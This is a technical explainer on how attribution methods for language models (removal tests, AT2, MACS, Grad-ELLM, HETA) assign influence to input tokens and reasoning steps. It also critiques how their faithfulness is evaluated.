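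### Testing scores by removing tokens

If removal defines influence, it can also test whether attribution scores are faithful. One common measure removes the k parts with the highest scores:

top-k drop = log p(output | full input) − log p(output | input without the top k)

If removing the five sentences that the method ranks highest lowers the output's probability from 0.50 to 0.05, the natural log of the probability drops by 2.3. A larger drop means the method found more influential sentences.

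The top-k drop tests only the k highest scores. To test the others as well, Cohen-Wang and colleagues also remove random sets of parts, add up the scores of the parts that remain, and check how closely the ranking of these sums matches the ranking of the resulting probabilities. They call this rank correlation the linear datamodeling score.

The results of both tests depend on how the researcher removes a token. Deleting it shifts the positions of all later tokens, and replacing its embedding with zeros leaves an unnatural vector at its position. Blocking attention to it has the same side effects as a knockout. If the first token is an attention sink, a method that ranks it highest can look faithful just because removing it takes away the model's sink.

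Repeated information causes another problem. If two sentences both state that a shop opens at noon, removing either one may not change the answer, even though removing both would. Testing sentences one at a time would then suggest that neither matters.

### Scores that depend on how much text remains

Two widely used measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, remove tokens at random in proportion to their scores. Let s(i) be the score of token i, between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, which tests whether the important tokens are sufficient, the researcher keeps each token's embedding with probability s(i) and otherwise replaces it with zeros. For Soft-NC, which tests whether the scores cover everything important, the probability of keeping it is 1 − s(i). With Δ as the resulting change in the next-token probabilities, and Δ₀ as the change when the whole input is zero,

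Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀

Soft-NC = Δ / Δ₀

Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that these measures favor methods that give high scores overall. Suppose method A scores four words 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and method B gives each word half that score. Both rank the words in the same order, but in the Soft-NS test A keeps 1.6 words on average and B keeps 0.8. A is likely to preserve more of the prediction simply because it keeps more of the text.

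The differences are large in practice. Huang and Chan measured several methods on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan developed. To make the comparison fairer, they raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

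With this correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS in both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. But most methods clearly beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models needed more context or whether the methods ranked the top words badly.

The correction equalizes the average number of words kept, but other differences between the scores remain. To match A's average of 0.4 in the example, method B needs an α of about 0.54, which turns its scores into 0.61, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. A still keeps the most important word 80% of the time and B only 61% of the time, although their original scores differed only by a factor of two. This difference is partly intended, because Huang and Chan want to reward scores that work as calibrated probabilities, but it makes the test unsuitable for comparing rankings alone.

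### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use removal to teach their method, AT2, which attention heads are informative. The score of a source s, such as a sentence in the prompt, is

score(s) = Σ θ(h) × attention(h, s)

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers. The attention of head h to s is the total weight it gives to the tokens in s, averaged over the generated tokens. To find the coefficients θ, AT2 works as follows:

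1. Have the model answer many prompts, and record every head's attention.
2. For each answer, hide a random half of the sources by blocking attention to them in all layers, and record the answer's new probability. Repeat this with other random halves.
3. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the visible sources correlate as closely as possible with these probabilities (after a logit transformation).
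4. For a new text, record the attention and apply the formula, with no further removals.

For example, suppose head A gives sentence 1 a weight of 0.30 and sentence 2 a weight of 0.05, while head B gives them 0.05 and 0.40. Averaging the heads ranks sentence 2 first, with 0.225 against 0.175. If removals have shown that head A is informative and head B isn't, their coefficients might be 1.0 and 0.1. The weighted sums are then 0.305 for sentence 1 and 0.09 for sentence 2.

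AT2 handles sinks in two ways. Its formula excludes attention to a start marker outside the chosen sources, and a head that attends to punctuation regardless of the content should get a small coefficient. A head that puts 97% of its weight on the start marker can still get a large coefficient if the other 3% goes to the right words. Perfectly diffuse heads are less useful because they give every token the same weight, which doesn't help rank them.

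The largest coefficients were mostly in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini and were spread more uniformly in Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, so the useful heads were not concentrated in late layers. Always using the last layer, or always averaging all the heads, would therefore suit some models better than others.

AT2 did better than averaged attention and gradients on the two removal measures when tested on summaries and questions about supplied texts. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each text using many removals. These results held even for Phi-3.5-mini, for which averaged attention did poorly. AT2 also worked nearly as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the task itself, so it hadn't just learned patterns specific to one dataset.

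Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a text takes less than half the time of one run. A method that needs 32 runs per text would reach 64,000 runs after 2,000 texts, so AT2 saves computation only when analysing many outputs of the same model.

AT2's main weakness is that it adds up separate effects, so it can't represent two sentences that matter only together, or two that can replace each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also mention that attention helps to produce all the candidates for the next token, not only the one selected. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads may attend to evidence for both, and the weights don't show which evidence supported the word it produced.

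### Attention that stays high across layers

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, propose a simpler method, MACS, that requires no training. At each generation step, it looks only at the attention from the current position to the input tokens. In each layer l, it takes the largest weight that any head gives to token j and computes

m(l, j) = 0.8 × largest weight + 0.2

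MACS multiplies these values over all layers to get the token's score, then standardizes the scores across the input. The 0.2 prevents a single layer that ignores a token from reducing its score to zero. If one head in one layer gives the token a weight of 0.9, that layer's factor is 0.92 instead of 0.20, which makes the score 4.6 times as high. Two such layers make it 21 times as high.

Diffuse layers have almost no effect on the ranking. If every head in a layer spreads its weight evenly over 200 tokens, each token's factor is 0.204, so all the scores shrink by the same proportion. Sinks can distort the ranking more, because they receive the steady attention that MACS rewards. Lan and colleagues evaluated only the tokens of the supplied context and excluded special tokens, so the start marker couldn't affect the ranking, but periods and line breaks inside the context still could.

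They compared MACS with attention rollout, AttnLRP and AtMan on Llama 3.1 8B. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues (2024), starts from the output's score and distributes it backwards through the layers, using rules meant to preserve the total. It therefore draws on the model's whole computation and not just its attention weights. AtMan changes the attention scores for one input token at a time and measures the effect on the output.

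The first two columns of results come from 350 questions about short texts. Answer ranking measures how highly a method ranks the words of the correct answer within the text. For faithfulness, Lan and colleagues blocked attention to up to 20% of the context, starting either with the highest or with the lowest scores, and compared how well the model's original answer survived. Memory and speed come from summarizing news articles:

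| Method | Answer ranking | Faithfulness | Peak memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attribution | – | – | 16.1 GB | 7.5 |
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 | – | – |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | 42.6 GB | 3.0 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | 16.3 GB | 1.7 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | 24.1 GB | 3.5 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | 18.0 GB | 5.7 |

The confidence intervals for MACS and AttnLRP overlap on both measures of quality, so the results don't separate the two methods. MACS clearly uses fewer computing resources, and its memory advantage is larger than the paper states. The paper reports memory increases of 11% for MACS and 33% for AttnLRP, but the figures in the table work out to 12% and 50%. Rollout and AtMan failed on some of the longer articles, so their resource figures are averages over the articles they completed.

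The answer ranking is a generous measure because, for each question, Lan and colleagues used the generation step at which a method ranked the correct answer best. A user who doesn't know the answer couldn't choose that step. AtMan produces only one map per answer, so it had no choice of steps. The faithfulness scores are the fairer comparison because they average over the steps.

In 98% of cases, the best step for MACS came before the model began to write the answer. For example, attention to "France" in the text was already high when the model had written only part of "Normandy is located in". A heatmap made at the answer token can therefore miss the step at which the model attended most clearly to the source.

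#### Is diffuse attention to blame for rollout's errors?

Lan and colleagues give three reasons for rollout's poor results: influence weakens along long routes, the vectors of different tokens become more alike, and attention spreads out in long texts. But they didn't measure how diffuse the attention was, and another of their experiments suggests a different cause, so their explanation is weak evidence that diffuse attention makes attribution harder.

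Averaging the heads in MACS instead of taking the largest weight lowered the answer ranking score only from 0.601 to 0.570. This version still used only the current position's direct attention in each layer. Rollout also averages the heads, but it follows the averaged weights through every intermediate position, and it scored only 0.147. Most of rollout's error on this task therefore probably comes from multiplying the matrices, which also builds up a bias toward early tokens, rather than from diffuse attention in any single layer. The task was to find an answer that appears in the text, so the result may not hold for tasks that require combining information from many places.

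### Adding gradients

A large attention weight doesn't show whether a token pushed the output toward or away from the chosen word. Grad-ELLM, the method that Huang and Chan tested alongside their corrected measures, adds this information. For each layer it computes

H(i) = max(0, λ(i) × Σ g(c) v(i, c))

where v(i, c) is entry c of token i's value vector and g(c) is the gradient of the chosen token's logit with respect to the same entry of the attention output. The sum estimates whether the content of token i raises the logit. The weight λ(i) says how strongly the current position attends to token i, and the maximum discards tokens that lower the logit.

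Instead of using the softmax weights, Grad-ELLM rescales the raw scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This prevents a sink from leaving the other tokens with almost no weight. With scores of 10, 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives the first token more than 99.9% of the weight, while the rescaled weights are 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The sink still has the largest λ, but its final score can be small if its value vector is short.

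In a diffuse head, the rescaling makes almost even attention look highly selective. Scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 give softmax weights of about 0.33 each, but rescaled weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. A heatmap from Grad-ELLM therefore can't show how widely a layer spreads its attention.

Grad-ELLM adds up the scores from 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers. Huang and Chan chose the number separately for each model and dataset, using the same measures they then used to compare the methods. This gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods without such a setting. Using all the layers wasn't always best, so additional layers can add noise.

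When the number of retained words was controlled, Grad-ELLM had the highest average Soft-NC on both models, at 0.919 and 0.520, just ahead of DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, at 0.887 and 0.517. The 0.919 average depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.550 on that model, below plain last-layer attention at 0.567. Grad-ELLM didn't have the highest average Soft-NS on either model.

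Last-layer attention also had the highest average Soft-NS in Llama 3.1 70B, and in Mistral 7B it was the best method at finding words whose deletion changed a classification. But when Huang and Chan kept all attention weights at their original values while removing words, several methods consistently beat it. In that test, a word can affect the output only through its content, not by changing where heads attend. The advantage of last-layer attention therefore depends partly on letting the model redirect its attention after words are removed.

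Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds per film review on Llama 3.1 8B, about the same as reading out the attention. Plain gradients took 0.63 seconds, integrated gradients 6.45 and Value Zeroing 45.2. Since no method performed best on every test, the faster methods are a reasonable place to start.

### Adding curvature and masking

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that gradients can miss influence altogether. The function x² has a gradient of 0 at x = 0, for example, yet moving x to 1 changes the result by 1. HETA therefore also measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient itself changes. Its score for token i is

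score(i) = M(i) × (0.5 × S(i) + 0.5 × K(i))

M is a version of attention rollout that also accounts for the length of the value vectors, with the scores scaled to sum to 1. S measures the curvature of the output's log-probability with respect to the token's vector. K measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the researcher masks the token.

Because the score is multiplied by M, rollout can outweigh the masking test. Suppose masking a name changes the prediction strongly, with a K of 2.0, but rollout gives the name an M of only 0.001. Its score, leaving out the curvature, is 0.001. The first token might have a K of 0.1 but an M of 0.5, and would score 0.025. The value vectors reduce this problem for sinks with short vectors, but they don't remove rollout's general bias toward early tokens.

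In the published formula, the curvature term measures only how the entries of one token's vector interact with one another, so it can't detect two tokens that matter only in combination. For Llama 3.1 70B, Pramanik and colleagues computed the term in only the last six of the 80 layers to save time. In those layers, the vector at a position may have little to do with the input token there.

HETA's reported results are much better than all the others. On one set of texts with GPT-J, it had a Soft-NC of 10.3, while the next best method had 2.05. But Pramanik and colleagues didn't control the number of retained words, so the gap may not reflect better attribution. Their Soft-NS scores range from −0.22 to 2.60, although Huang and Chan's formula only allows values from 0 to 1. The two papers evidently use the same names for different calculations, so their numbers can't be compared.

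Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 texts, each with a story passage followed by a scientific passage that contains the answer to a question. A method scores well if it assigns its attribution to the relevant words in the scientific passage and not to the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10, depending on the model. The paper defines the attributions so that they add up to 1, so no score should exceed 1, and the published values must be on another scale.

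The comparison also depends on the order of the passages, because the irrelevant passage always comes first. Rollout is biased toward early tokens, which would explain its negative scores on all four models. Any method that favours recent tokens would have an advantage. Swapping the passages in half of the texts would separate these position biases from real attribution.

HETA also requires a lot of computation, because it needs a separate masked run for every input token in addition to the curvature calculations. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that it is slow and needs a lot of memory for long texts. They didn't compare it with AT2, MACS, AttnLRP or Grad-ELLM, so there is no good evidence that it is more faithful than these methods, which require less computation.

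### Answers that follow long reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, and these thoughts become part of the text that the model attends to. Suppose that in a problem, a train carries 48 passengers, then 17 get off and 9 get on. The model writes "48 − 17 = 31" and "31 + 9 = 40", and then answers "40". An attribution method will probably trace the answer to the second calculation. Hiding "48" in the problem might hardly affect the answer, because the thoughts already contain "40".

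This doesn't mean that the problem text was unimportant. There are two different questions to ask:

- Would the model still give this answer if it kept its thoughts but could no longer read the number in the problem?
- Would it have reached this answer if the number had never been there?

Researchers can answer the first question with removal tests that keep the generated text fixed. To answer the second, they have to let the model generate its reasoning again, which takes much more compute and can lead to a completely different solution.

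Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply AT2 to a model's reasoning as well as to the prompt. On reading problems and questions about political opinions, AT2 again predicted the effects of removing text better than averaged attention or gradients did in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Its scores show which sentences of the reasoning the final answer depended on. Researchers could use them to find, for instance, that a reason the model stated at length made no difference to its conclusion.

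To trace the answer back to the prompt, the method then attributes the important thoughts to parts of the prompt. Suppose an answer depends 70% on one thought and 30% on another. If the first thought depends 80% on a number in the prompt and the second depends 10% on it, the number's total share is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. FlowTracer follows attention through generated tokens in a similar way.

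This calculation works only if the scores are shares of a whole. Drops in log-probability are not shares, so the researcher has to convert them first, which hides any contributions that cancelled each other out. Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each of ten steps assigns 90% of its attribution correctly, only about 35% follows the right path from beginning to end.

Attributing each of 200 sentences of reasoning with 32 removals would also take 6,400 model runs for one answer. A method that uses recorded attention avoids these runs, and AT2 can reuse the coefficients it has already learned. But if such a method assigns some influence wrongly at every step, the resulting chain can still be unreliable.

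MACS handles generated tokens much more crudely. It takes the attention that the current position gives to earlier output and spreads it evenly over the input tokens. Within one head, this adds the same amount to every token, so it can't change their order. As expected, leaving the step out changed the answer ranking score only from 0.601 to 0.600. Those answers were short, so the experiment provides little evidence about long reasoning, but an even spread can't recover which part of the prompt led to which step of the reasoning.

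### What a heatmap can tell a user

A heatmap of a single head shows which positions the head attended to from one position in one layer. If a token has a weight near zero, the head took almost nothing directly from that token's position. The token could still have influenced the output through another head, an earlier layer or reasoning that the model wrote earlier. A token with a high weight may have influenced the output, although the evidence is weaker in later layers.

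An evenly coloured map is harder to interpret because it may come from one diffuse head, from averaging several narrow heads with different targets, or from a colour scale that magnifies small differences. Interpreting it requires knowing which heads and layers it includes, whether it leaves out the first token, and whether all the maps use the same scale. An uncoloured area may still be relevant. For example, MACS often highlighted only a small part of the relevant object when Lan and colleagues applied it to a model that describes images.

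To find out whether a highlighted passage mattered, the user can remove it and measure the probability of the same answer again, then do the same with an unhighlighted passage of similar length. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.20 without the highlighted passage but only to 0.78 without the other one, the model very probably relied on the highlighted text. If both removals lower it to 0.20, the highlighted passage had no more effect than the other one. If neither has an effect, the answer may appear in more than one place, so the next step is to remove all the passages that contain it at once.
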